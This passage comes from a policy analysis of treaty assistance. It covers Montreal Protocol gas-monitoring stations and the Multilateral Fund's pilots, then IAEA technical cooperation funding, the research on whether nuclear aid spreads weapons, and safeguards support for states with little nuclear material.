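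This qualifies Zhao's favourable assessment of sector-wide agreements. China seems to have kept new firms under control while the payments lasted, and it had enough engineers and laboratories when that control weakened. Technical capacity is therefore not enough if the government stops monitoring, and a fund that stops checking when its payments end will not detect the lapse.

The scientists who discovered the emissions worked for networks that the Fund had not paid for. NOAA runs one. Another, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), brings together research groups in several countries, and research agencies fund most of its work. Scientists had chosen the sites mainly to study the atmosphere, and it was partly luck that two of them were downwind of eastern China. If the workshops had been in southern Africa or inland South America, Montzka's team would still have detected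 the global rise in emissions, but nobody could have said where it came from.

### The gap in HFC-23

A larger discrepancy, involving HFC-23, remains unexplained. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. By the treaty's conversion factor, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable.

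The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025) gives two estimates of emissions in 2023. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel calculated from the concentration in the air, as Montzka did for CFC-11, that the world had emitted 14,200 tonnes. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel added up the known industrial sources, partly from governments' reports, and got 1,600–3,700 tonnes. After allowing for uncertainty, the panels put the gap at 9,600–13,300 tonnes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). At the treaty's conversion factor, that is roughly 140–200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as the Netherlands emits.

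Other fluorinated gases also form HFC-23 when they break down in the air, but this adds less than 220 tonnes a year. The Scientific Assessment Panel suggested that plants may be destroying less of the gas than they report, or that emissions from some source have grown unrecorded since 2015. In the same year, a UN scheme that had paid factories to destroy HFC-23 stopped supporting the market for the resulting credits. Asked about this, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel called any link speculative. Regional measurements account for only about 43% of global emissions of the gas, so stations cannot locate most of the rest.

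The problem is also diplomatic. At the November 2025 meeting, one delegation wanted the panels to examine the discrepancy in eastern China in more detail. Others objected to naming a region, so the parties removed the reference. They also deleted a line urging the Fund to pay developing countries adequately for cutting HFC-23. In the final decision, the parties asked the panels for another update and invited governments to submit data voluntarily.

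The November 2026 decision is similarly mild. It encourages governments to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, again voluntarily, and asks the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reported. This may still help, because several governments and research groups have measurements they have not shared. But illegal producers are unlikely to volunteer data, and the decision doesn't give anyone the right to inspect plants.

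### Ten places for new stations

The parties have meanwhile been planning stations in regions where coverage is poor. The Vienna Convention, the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol, has a trust fund for ozone research. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* describes it as a voluntary fund, set up in 2003, to which developing countries can apply. In 2025 the fund's advisory committee added six more experts in monitoring the controlled gases.

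The committee combined maps of likely future emissions with wind records to find places where a station would pick up large sources within roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) lists the ten places the committee chose.

| Priority | Region | Possible host |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Southern Asia | India or Bangladesh |
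| Now | South-East Asia | Viet Nam |
| Now | Southern Africa | Botswana or South Africa |
| Now | Middle East | Saudi Arabia |
| Now | Central and southern South America | Brazil or Argentina |
| Later | North Africa | Algeria |
| Later | West Africa | Nigeria |
| Later | Northern South America | Ecuador |
| Later | North America | Mexico |
| Later | Eastern Europe | Russia |

The European Union funded a trial on Bhola Island in Bangladesh from February 2023 to June 2025, in which the University of Dhaka filled flasks with air and the University of Bristol analysed them. The organisers found that a station needs a tower at least 30 metres high, reliable electricity, air conditioning, an internet connection, security, a road and somebody who can get flasks through customs without delay. They recommended pairing each host institution with an experienced one in a richer country. The trial produced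 useful measurements, but the laboratory skills stayed in Bristol, so Bangladesh gained only part of the capacity to monitor these gases itself.

Under the plan for new sites, a local team simulates the winds and then collects air samples in flasks twice a week for about six months. If the site works, the team samples every other day for two years. After that, the station either starts daily flask sampling or installs an instrument that analyses the air on site every two hours.

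| Final type of station | Cost over five years (US$) | Running cost in each of years 3–5 (US$) | Samples a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument on site | 1.08–2.44 million | 114,000–287,000 | about 4,400 |
| Daily flasks sent to a central laboratory | 0.55–1.43 million | 92,500–168,600 | about 440 |

An on-site instrument produces ten times as many samples as flasks and needs local people who can calibrate and repair it. It therefore builds much more capacity, for up to twice the price. The secretariat estimated that, with overheads, five stations would cost US$5.2–12.5 million over five years and ten would cost US$10.4–25.1 million. Even the highest figure is less than 4% of the Fund's budget for 2027–2029.

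The running costs look large to a host government, though. Running an instrument costs more than the roughly US$100,000 a year that the Fund pays on average for a national ozone office, and the host's own ozone duties do not require a station. Sharing a site would help. The secretariat has asked the organisation that runs the nuclear test-ban monitoring stations whether flask sampling could use its buildings and masts, but the host states own those stations, so each case would need a legal review.

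The existing network also needs money. The WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). New stations in Africa or Asia would be less useful if the older ones closed, since regional readings mean little without a reliable baseline.

### The Fund's pilot projects

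In June 2026 the Fund's committee agreed for the first time to pay for stations of this kind. It set aside US$9.25 million for three pilot projects, including up to US$1.73 million for preparation. It added US$1.8 million to run three other stations, which the trust fund is to establish with a €4.5 million grant offered by the European Union. The WMO will become an implementing agency so that a body with experience of such stations can manage the projects.

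The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) presents the pilots as a way for countries to build their own monitoring capacity. The detailed rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), give less weight to that aim. They favour sites that already have buildings and qualified staff, and accept others only with a strong scientific justification. Applicants must also describe any funding that local institutions or the government could add. The approach is a sensible way to get reliable data soon, but it rewards countries that already have capacity. It also fits awkwardly with the Fund's duty to meet incremental costs, because hardly any government would run such a station without the treaty.

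Funding covers running costs for up to five years. The committee will consider what happens next at its 107th meeting, which will fall in late 2030 if it keeps to its usual two meetings a year. It expects the first requests for preparation money at its 102nd meeting, around the middle of 2028. A host that applies then will have to hire and train staff before it knows whether anyone will help pay them in the 2030s.

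The payment rule is particularly well designed. To receive each payment, a host must have spent more than a fifth of the previous one, and its station must make its data openly available. Payments do not depend on what the measurements show, so a host loses no money from the Fund if its station detects embarrassing emissions, as long as it publishes them.

### Why potential hosts hesitate

By July 2026 Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the secretariat they were interested in discussing or setting up stations. India and Saudi Arabia had also talked to the advisory committee but had not told the secretariat they were interested. In Bangkok that month, both insisted that hosting was voluntary, entirely the host's decision, and not a means of policing or enforcement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

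The CFC-11 case gives countries reason to worry about hosting a monitoring station. No party had set up the Gosan or Hateruma stations to enforce the treaty, but their measurements led to pressure on China, inspections and stricter regulation of its foam industry. The next country to face such pressure could be the host or one of its neighbours. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to agree to it. Such a rule would have let China block the two stations that traced the CFC-11, so the parties would be unwise to accept it. But the question points to a real problem for the host, which may have to answer to an angry neighbour for data that mainly benefit everyone else.

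Potential hosts are also concerned about funding. Brazil was keen to host but asked for long-term financial viability, and China called for sustained and predictable funding. Kenya wanted to upgrade the existing station in East Africa, which is not among the ten locations, and Mexico pointed out that it had infrastructure but was outside the five priority regions.

The Fund's model agreement adds legal risks for the host government, which is responsible for managing the project and for everything done on its behalf. The government must return all the equipment if the station closes or stops sharing data, which is fair, but also whenever the committee asks for it. A country could lose its instrument even after training its scientists for five years and publishing every reading. The agreement also does not settle who would pay if, for example, a company sued over a mistaken reading. The committee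 could easily fix the equipment problem by limiting recall to cases where the host has broken the agreement.

Open data is harder to compromise on, because others cannot check reports against measurements that only the host can see. But the timing can be somewhat flexible. For example, local scientists could have a short period to analyse and publish their results first. That would also give them a reason to learn the analysis instead of just collecting air samples for others.

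In Kigali in November 2026, the parties all acknowledged that governance, financing, data-sharing and liability mattered, but they could not agree on operating arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. The Ozone Secretariat's account does not name the governments that objected. The Fund's pilot money is still available because the committee approved it separately in June, but governments that apply for it must accept the committee's model agreement or persuade the committee to change it.

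## Technical cooperation at the International Atomic Energy Agency

Countries considering whether to host the new gas-monitoring stations worry about accepting help that could later count against them. IAEA members have been in a similar position since 1957, because the agency that provides them with nuclear technology also inspects how they use it. They still disagree about whether a state must satisfy the inspectors before it receives help.

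The agency's technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, visiting experts, courses and placements in foreign hospitals and laboratories, mostly in medicine and farming. In 2024 it had €135.4 million and supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the world's least developed, according to Rafael Grossi in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. That is an average of about €0.9 million each, and the total is less than half of what the Multilateral Fund had available per year in the same period.

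### Help in exchange for inspections

The agency grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 speech in which US President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology under international control. Article II of its Statute instructs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Article III forbids it to attach political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the Statute. Under Article XII, it can cut off assistance to a state that breaks its safeguards obligations and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

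Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can help to do so, with consideration for the needs of developing regions. But it specifies no sum, fund or donor, so a poor state cannot use it to claim a particular project and has to ask another government or the agency.

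The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency have different members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but they belong to the agency and can request its help. Tuvalu has joined the treaty but does not belong to the agency.

The G-77 and China (2026), the developing countries' negotiating group, called promoting and transferring nuclear technology the agency's "main statutory function". Iran's delegation to the IAEA likewise called technical assistance a core responsibility under the Statute (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million of the 2026 regular budget to verification and €31.1 million to managing technical cooperation. The technical cooperation projects themselves have separate funding, which the agency expected to reach €129.1 million. Verification and technical cooperation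 therefore receive similar sums before counting special donations for inspections.

### Where the project money comes from

Most of the project money comes from the voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund. Each year the members agree on a target for the fund, and the agency publishes each member's share, based on a scale much like the one for compulsory dues. The target for 2024 was €96 million. The US share was 25%, or €24 million, China's was 14.7%, or about €14.1 million, and Chad's was €2,880.

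The agency's rate of attainment is the payments received divided by the target. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives a rate of 95.0% for 2024, and the rate stayed between 92% and 99% throughout the previous decade. Donors to the Multilateral Fund had paid a similar share, 92%, by 2003, but only developed countries contribute to that fund, while the agency asks every member to contribute.

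| Year | Payments to the fund (€ million) | Other fund income (€ million) | Earmarked and in-kind (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 65.6 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 78.9 |
| 2020 | 80.7 | 4.2 | 44.1 | 129.1 |
| 2024 | 91.2 | 9.8 | 34.4 | 135.4 |
| 2026 (expected) | 92.1 | 2.0 | 35.0 | 129.1 |

Of the 177 members with a share in 2024, 111 paid it in full or more and 50 paid nothing. Most of the unpaid shares were small, with 34 of the 50 below €10,000. Nonpayment by richer members did more harm. Spain's unpaid share of €1.97 million equalled about 41% of the whole shortfall, and New Zealand, Chile and Iceland also paid nothing. Some poor members gave far more than the agency had asked. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each paid more than five times their share, although the sums were only €62,533 and €50,000.

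The agency also normally charges recipients 5% of the cost of their national programmes, with at least half due before the projects begin. In 2024 it billed Brazil €100,678 and Botswana €76,391, but did not bill Bangladesh, one of the least developed countries. The charge is supposed to discourage governments from requesting things they do not want. At 5% it can do little more than that, and it is too low to show whether a government could run a project alone. The agency is still trying to collect debts from an older version of the charge, including US$39,712 from North Korea, which left the agency in 1994.

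Donors can also give extra money for a purpose they choose. This earmarked money rose from 15% of the programme's resources in 2015 to 34% in 2020, and was 25% in 2024. It has made expensive projects possible, including most of the recent cancer work, but a donor willing to fund cancer clinics may not want to fund a laboratory that tests groundwater. The G-77 and China object that earmarked money, which fell in 2025, is unreliable and should not replace the main fund.

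By 31 December 2025, members had paid 99.6% of the fund's target for the year, the best rate in more than a decade, but a fall in earmarked money still reduced the programme's total new resources. The agency expected €129.1 million for 2026 and €128.1 million for 2027, both below the 2024 level even before adjusting for inflation.

### Late dues

While the voluntary fund was nearly full, the agency was running out of the money that members are legally required to pay. In November 2025 the EU (2025) referred to a serious cash shortage caused by late dues. By the following May, unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged its members for 2025, and the EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented. In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to the EU (2026),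 more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year.

In "Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources", a September 2026 column in *The Korea Times*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two of the agency's directors general, blame the crisis mainly on the United States and China, which together owe about 45% of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late. They regard the delays as bullying, because withholding that much money gives a government influence over what the agency does. The only penalty is the loss of voting rights once a member's arrears exceed two years of dues, so a large contributor can pay many months late every year without consequence.

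Bullying is one possible explanation. Another is that the United States has for decades paid many UN bodies late in the calendar year because its budget year begins in October. The agency also came close to running out of money in September 2023, when members owed more than €200 million and 44% of them were in arrears. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that Grossi did not know whether there would be money for salaries a month later. Members paid up in 2024 and the cash position recovered, but it worsened again the next year.

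The shortage affects technical cooperation even though technical cooperation has a separate fund, because the regular budget pays the officers who manage the projects and most of the scientists who choose the equipment and train the users. A cancer project can therefore have funding but no staff to order what it needs. The members also froze the 2026–2027 regular budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, cutting €51 million from the original proposal.

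The record of the voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund complicates the case for compulsory contributions. The fund reached 99.6% of its target in 2025, so the United States and China, which account for about 40% of it, must have paid almost their full shares. Both were paying their compulsory dues late at the time. Part of the reason is probably that donors agree to the fund's target in advance and keep it to a sum they are willing to pay. The fund is also much smaller than the regular budget. Making contributions compulsory creates a legal claim to the money but does not ensure that it arrives on time.

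### From a request to a working cancer clinic

The programme runs in two-year cycles, and each project starts with a request from a government. The country and the agency agree on a medium-term plan, the Country Programme Framework, which they renew every few years. A liaison officer in the capital then collects proposals from ministries, hospitals and universities. For the 2028–2029 cycle, the IAEA asked for short outlines by 31 May 2026, nineteen months before the first project can start. IAEA staff and the national team develop the accepted outlines into full designs, and the Board of Governors normally votes on them in the November before the cycle begins.

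Governments plan against a fixed figure, which the agency advised them to set at the amount their national programme received in the previous cycle, minus anything already committed to continuing projects. This keeps requests realistic, but it also tends to keep small programmes small. When the fund cannot cover an approved project, the agency lists the project as awaiting money, and a donor may pay for it.

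A ministry of health may, for example, request a linear accelerator for radiotherapy, a machine that uses electricity to produce radiation that destroys tumours. The machine costs far more than a small country's usual allocation, so the project depends on money from a donor or the government itself. The government must also supply a room with thick concrete walls, reliable power and a radiation safety regulator that can license the clinic. The clinic needs doctors, technicians and medical physicists, who calculate and check each dose. Physicists take years to train, and many learn on placements abroad that the agency pays for.

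By mid-2025 the agency's cancer initiative, Rays of Hope, had supplied linear accelerators to Kenya, Malawi and Niger, and scanners to Benin and Senegal. Nearly 100 countries had asked for help. The initiative also uses 18 established hospitals and institutes as regional training centres, 11 of them in developing countries. Trainees from neighbouring countries can then learn with equipment and patient loads similar to those at home.

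Uganda's only radiotherapy machine, at Mulago Hospital in Kampala, dated from 1995 and used a cobalt-60 source. Cobalt-60 loses half its strength every 5.3 years, so treatments take longer until someone pays for a new source. The machine broke down for good in 2016, and patients had to travel to Kenya or go without radiotherapy until a replacement entered service in late 2017. Uganda and the IAEA shared its cost.

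After two decades of treating patients, Uganda's cancer service had staff who could use a new machine as soon as it was ready, and the country has since added linear accelerators. On the test for technical capacity, Uganda had its own staff but no means of replacing the old machine. A project that set aside money every year for a replacement would have avoided most of the gap, but a two-year cycle gives nobody a reason to plan for a breakdown twenty years away.

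In the 1990s the agency helped Tanzania remove the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, from Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar. A laboratory at Tanga, on the mainland, bred flies and sterilised the males with radiation, and aircraft released the sterile males over the island. Wild females that mated with them had no young. Trappers caught the last wild fly in 1996, and the releases stopped at the end of 1997. The island has stayed free of the fly without further spending on aircraft or sterile males, because it is too far from the mainland for new flies to cross.

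Tanzania kept the laboratory and people who knew how to run it, but farmers on Unguja would have kept the benefit even if the laboratory had closed. A project that eliminates a problem is easier to sustain than a clinic, which needs money every year. Few nuclear projects eliminate a problem, and mainland areas lack the sea that protects Unguja.

### What the agency counts

The agency's published figures on technical cooperation mostly measure activity. In 2024 it supported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits, and more than 3,700 people attended its courses. Grossi also reported an implementation rate of 86%, the share of the budget spent or committed. Buying an instrument raises this rate by the same amount whether or not anyone uses it.

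Under ZODIAC, the International Atomic Energy Agency's programme to detect animal diseases that can infect people, 151 countries had named a national coordinator by mid-2025 and 129 had designated a laboratory. Just over 50 of the laboratories had received equipment and training and could do the tests. The agency deserves credit for publishing all three figures rather than only the first. But the last figure covers laboratories soon after delivery, when nearly all equipment works, so it doesn't show how many will still be able to do the tests years later.

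The agency's internal oversight office evaluates parts of the programme, while national project teams report on their own progress. These teams know their projects best, but they also hope for another project, so their reports are not enough to establish whether the results lasted. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the programme from outside in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). It found the programme's impact on members' needs unclear, partly because the agency had not updated its performance measures since 2002.

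The review is old, and the agency has since changed how it plans and monitors projects. But sixteen years after the GAO's criticism, the 2026–2027 budget still describes knowledge tests and follow-up surveys of trainees as pilots. Both are better than counting participants. A survey can show whether a physicist still works in the clinic three years later, but it will miss a clinic whose staff have all left, since nobody there is likely to answer. Visiting a sample of old projects would tell the agency more. The visitors would only need to check whether the equipment runs, who pays for repairs and whether the people trained on it are still there.

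Members disagree about whether the existing rules for screening and evaluating projects are sufficient. The G-77 and China considered them so, while the EU (2026) supported verifiable indicators of results and sustainability. Some recipients may fear that stricter evaluation would become a way to refuse them assistance, and they have some reason to, given the programme's history.

### Aid to states under suspicion

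The GAO also objected that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had received more than US$55 million in technical cooperation funding between 1997 and 2007. It suggested that Congress consider withholding the US share of that spending. The IAEA answered that it judged requests on technical merit and did not exclude countries for political reasons.

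The US terrorism list is a poor guide to proliferation risk, since only two of its four countries, Iran and Syria, were under investigation by the agency for undeclared nuclear work. A more serious finding was that the US Department of Energy received only the titles of 1,519 (97%) of the 1,565 proposed projects it reviewed for proliferation risk from 1998 to 2006. A title such as "materials analysis" is not enough to tell whether a project would help a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

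The Board of Governors sometimes refuses or stops projects. In November 2006 it declined to help Iran with the safety of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons. After the UN Security Council restricted nuclear aid to Iran, the board suspended more than twenty other Iranian projects in early 2007 and let the rest continue, including medical ones. It was less strict with Syria. In November 2008 it approved a study of sites for a Syrian nuclear power plant, over Western objections, while inspectors were investigating a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed there the year before.

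In June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, signed an agreement with Syria's new government on cancer care and farming, and raised the possibility of nuclear power. Syria had just promised immediate access to sites connected with its past nuclear work, but the agency had not yet finished its inquiry. The aid may well have made cooperation easier. If so, the agency was using it as an incentive, which is hard to reconcile with the view that aid has nothing to do with a state's conduct.

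The G-77 and China reject all conditions, including good nuclear security and alignment with UN development goals, arguing that such conditions conflict with the Statute and the programme's own rules. Their position is strongest where the condition is unrelated to the project, since a cancer patient in Damascus has no influence over a reactor inquiry. It is weakest for projects that teach skills useful for weapons. Article II requires the agency to keep its help from being used for military purposes, which it can hardly do without asking why the recipient wants the skills. Members have struggled to agree on much lately. According to Russia's mission, cited in the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's report *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), the agency's General Conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions in September 2026.

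### Does nuclear aid spread nuclear weapons?

The case for attaching conditions to aid, despite the disputes they cause, depends on whether the aid could contribute to weapons programmes. Civil and military nuclear programmes rely on some of the same knowledge. For example, someone who has learned to handle spent reactor fuel safely knows part of what is needed to extract plutonium from it. Political scientists have tried to measure whether states that receive aid are more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

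Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is the best-known attempt to test whether civil nuclear help encourages weapons programmes. It uses a list, compiled by the political scientist James Keeley, of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. For each country and year, Fuhrmann compared the number of agreements with whether the country started a weapons programme, controlling for factors such as wealth and military disputes. Countries with many agreements were several times as likely to start one, and the link was strongest for those that also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann concluded that even ordinary civil help carries a risk, because it lowers the cost of a bomb and gives leaders confidence that their scientists could build one.

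*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) separates the agency's projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, from its projects in fields such as medicine and farming. States that received fuel-cycle help were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons after 1972, and the effect was large enough to matter. This result is more useful to the agency than Fuhrmann's because it concerns the agency's own projects and identifies a kind of project it could examine more closely.

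Even if technical help greatly raises a country's relative chance of starting a weapons programme, the yearly risk can remain small. Suppose that 16 of 130 countries start programmes over 50 years. That is 16 starts in 6,500 yearly observations, or an average chance of about one in 400 per country per year. If help made a country four times as likely to start, its yearly chance would be about one in 100. The estimates are also fragile because starts are rare. Researchers disagree about which states seriously sought weapons and when they began, and reclassifying or redating two or three cases can noticeably change the result.

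Reverse causation is a bigger difficulty. The wish for weapons may lead to the aid, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to request civil nuclear help. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 10 secretly want the option of a bomb. Six of those 10 request fuel-cycle help, as do 9 of the other 90, and all 15 receive it. Half of the 10 later start a weapons programme, and the share is the same with or without aid. Three of the 15 recipients (20%) therefore start one, compared with 2 of the 85 other countries (2.4%). Recipients are more than eight times as likely to start a programme, even though the aid has no effect.

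Researchers try to separate the effect of nuclear aid from a government's existing wish for a bomb by measuring aid in the years before the decision to seek one, and by using statistical models that predict who receives aid. Neither method can fully remove the problem, because a government may plan for a decade before it makes a formal decision, and its intentions are secret. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann found that they often give nuclear help for strategic reasons, for example to strengthen an ally or an enemy's enemy. Such countries tend to have dangerous neighbours, which also gives them a reason to want a bomb.

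Pakistan shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Canada agreed in the 1960s to build Pakistan a power reactor, and Pakistan's leaders decided in early 1972 to seek a bomb. The help came first, as Fuhrmann's theory requires. But the decision also came weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India and, with Bangladesh's independence, about half of its population. The trained scientists probably made the project seem possible, but it is hard to believe they were the reason for it.

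Some critics accept that nuclear help can be dangerous but blame a narrower kind. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined "sensitive assistance", meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and found that countries that received it were much more likely to acquire weapons. On this view, Fuhrmann's list of agreements mixes a few dangerous transfers with many harmless ones. Counting agreements is also a crude measure of help, because some never led to a project.

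Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons than other states. Miller accepted that such programmes increase technical ability, but argued that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and make a country dependent on suppliers that can stop selling fuel and parts. Miller studied countries with power programmes, whereas most recipients of the agency's help have no reactor, so the result doesn't directly contradict Brown and Kaplow's. A country that learns about the fuel cycle without building a power industry gains some technical ability while depending less on foreign suppliers.

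The most plausible conclusion is that fuel-cycle help makes weapons somewhat easier to build for a government that already wants them, and that the published figures overstate its effect on whether governments want them. Very little of the evidence concerns the programme's largest areas of spending in 2025, which were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security. Nobody has shown that a radiotherapy machine or sterile flies bring a country closer to a bomb. The research therefore supports closely screening a small number of projects by subject, with full descriptions available to the board, much more than it supports cutting off whole countries. This screening would still fall mostly on states that want nuclear power, which would have to explain plans that richer states never had to put to a committee.

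## Helping states with little nuclear material meet safeguards duties

Countries without a reactor must still account for any nuclear material they have, which is hard for a government without a nuclear specialist. The IAEA therefore teaches governments to do their part of safeguards checks, separately from its technical cooperation work.

### What a country without a reactor has to do

In safeguards, nuclear material means uranium, plutonium or thorium. The cobalt in an old radiotherapy machine is radioactive but is not nuclear material, so the government does not have to report it. But the shield around the cobalt, like the shields in the portable cameras that engineers use to inspect pipeline welds, may be made of depleted uranium, which does count. Shields like these may be the only nuclear material in the poorest countries. *Understanding States' Experiences in Safeguards* (Mayhew, Kirsten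 and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with officials from 17 states, many of them developing countries, and concluded that training should start with what a country has to report.

The government must set up a system to account for nuclear material and assign an office to run it. That office keeps an inventory of each item's location, weight and holder. Under the current rules, it sends the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material in the country and then reports imports and exports. To report accurately, it has to know about every contractor who brings in a radiography camera shielded with depleted uranium, even for a few months, so it needs a licensing law and help from customs officers. The government must also admit inspectors if the IAEA sends them.

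Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that the agency drew up after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. It requires a government to declare, among other things, uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and exports of specialised equipment, and to update the declaration every year. An update that reports no changes takes a few minutes to write, but someone must first check with the mining ministry and the universities.

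### Why the agency rewrote the small quantities protocol

In 1974 the IAEA began offering states with very little nuclear material a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed duties in a safeguards agreement. To qualify, a state had to have no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and stay below set limits, including 1 kilogram of plutonium and 20 tonnes of the depleted uranium used in shields. A country with 40 weld cameras containing 15 kilograms of depleted uranium each, and one radiotherapy machine containing 200 kilograms, would have 800 kilograms in total, or 4% of the limit.

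Without an initial report or the right to inspect, the agency could not check whether a state was still below the limits that qualified it for a protocol. In 2005 the Board of Governors revised the protocol. The new text restores the initial report and the right to inspect, and requires early design information on any planned nuclear facility. A state that has a facility or plans one can no longer have a protocol.

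Governments have been slow to accept the new text. Mayhew and colleagues report that at the end of 2022, 17 years after the board's decision, 23 of the 98 protocols in force still had the old text. According to the IAEA, the number had fallen to 18 by June 2024 and to 13 a year later. The most worrying case was Saudi Arabia, which still had the old protocol in early 2023 although it had nearly finished building its first reactor. It gave the protocol up in the year to June 2025. Some of the remaining states are waiting on events they do not control. Yemen, for example, could not amend its protocol until its parliament was able to meet.

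### Who pays

IAEA members pay for inspections through their compulsory dues. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that most of the agency's regular budget goes to safeguards. The IAEA budget for 2026 allocates 39% of operational spending to verification, which is the largest share but well under half. Inspectors made nearly 3,000 field visits in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

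Under the standard safeguards agreement, each government pays for its own duties, except for extraordinary expenses that the agency requests and agrees to cover. A poor state therefore pays for its own accounting office. Help for these offices comes largely from voluntary donors. Besides the agency, the main provider is the United States, whose Department of Energy runs its own safeguards training programme. Many officials named it in the interviews, and Mayhew and colleagues urged other rich countries to share the cost.

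This split has a legal reason. The agency's agreements require it to carry out inspections, and the EU (2026) has argued that members must therefore fund them. No agreement requires anyone to train nuclear material accountants in states such as Haiti. Members' compulsory contributions therefore pay inspectors' salaries, while voluntary contributions support the record-keeping that inspectors check, even though inspections are much less useful if the records are wrong.

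The Multilateral Fund helps pay for national ozone offices. Giving its minimum office grant of US$60,000 a year to each of the 99 states that had a small quantities protocol in June 2025 would cost about US$5.9 million a year, roughly 3% of what the agency spends on verification. The real cost would be lower because some of these states are rich and would not need the grant. Nobody has set up such a grant for safeguards. It would not guarantee a competent official, but interviewees repeatedly mentioned a lack of money for salaries.

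### Courses, advisory missions and COMPASS

The IAEA's cheapest form of help is training. In the year to June 2025 it trained about 358 people from 147 states at more than 20 events, an average of two to three per state. It also ran a nine-month traineeship for eight young professionals from countries including Togo, Rwanda and the Philippines. The traineeship teaches far more than a one-week course, but it has trained only 191 people since 1983.

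A government can also request an advisory mission, in which a team of experts examines the country's safeguards law, accounting, trade controls, information systems, inspections and staffing, and recommends changes. Only Bolivia and Cameroon received one that year.

In 2020 Grossi launched COMPASS to combine these kinds of help into a multi-year programme. The agency and the government agree on a workplan, and the agency then matches the country with up to three partner states that supply experts, visits or training. The pilot ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the next cycle, which began in January 2024 and which the agency's head of safeguards described as complete in November 2026.

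All of these eleven countries except Guatemala, Rwanda and Cameroon had a reactor or were building one. Favoring such countries is a reasonable use of scarce money, because an accounting failure matters more in Bangladesh, which has a new nuclear power plant, than in a country with 40 weld cameras. But it leaves the smallest offices, which have the least capacity, mostly with short courses.

COMPASS can supply software, measuring devices, legal advice and training, but its list of support does not include salaries. It also has no secure funding of its own. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, nine members had given money for the cycle, and the initiative needed more to continue.

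The agency counted 16 activities in 2024, the cycle's first year. Eight were launch events and bilateral meetings. The other eight were all for Bangladesh or Ghana and included a mock inspection, training in nuclear accounting and sessions on writing procedures. The agency had planned the first year mainly for assessing needs, so the low count is not a sign of failure, and counting activities is a poor way to judge progress. In the twelve months to June 2025 there were 20 activities, again including only one mock inspection.

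The agency credits the pilot with new laws, regulations or procedures in the seven countries and with better technical capabilities. On the agency's page *COMPASS*, Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an official at Malaysia's nuclear regulator, calls the programme a "game changer" that helped the country revise its regulations, write technical guidelines and improve training within two years. These are concrete results, and clear licence conditions let a regulator do more. However, both the agency and the recipient had reasons to praise the programme. The agency has planned an evaluation of the programme's lasting effects, but its progress brief gives no results from one.

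### Signed letters and empty posts

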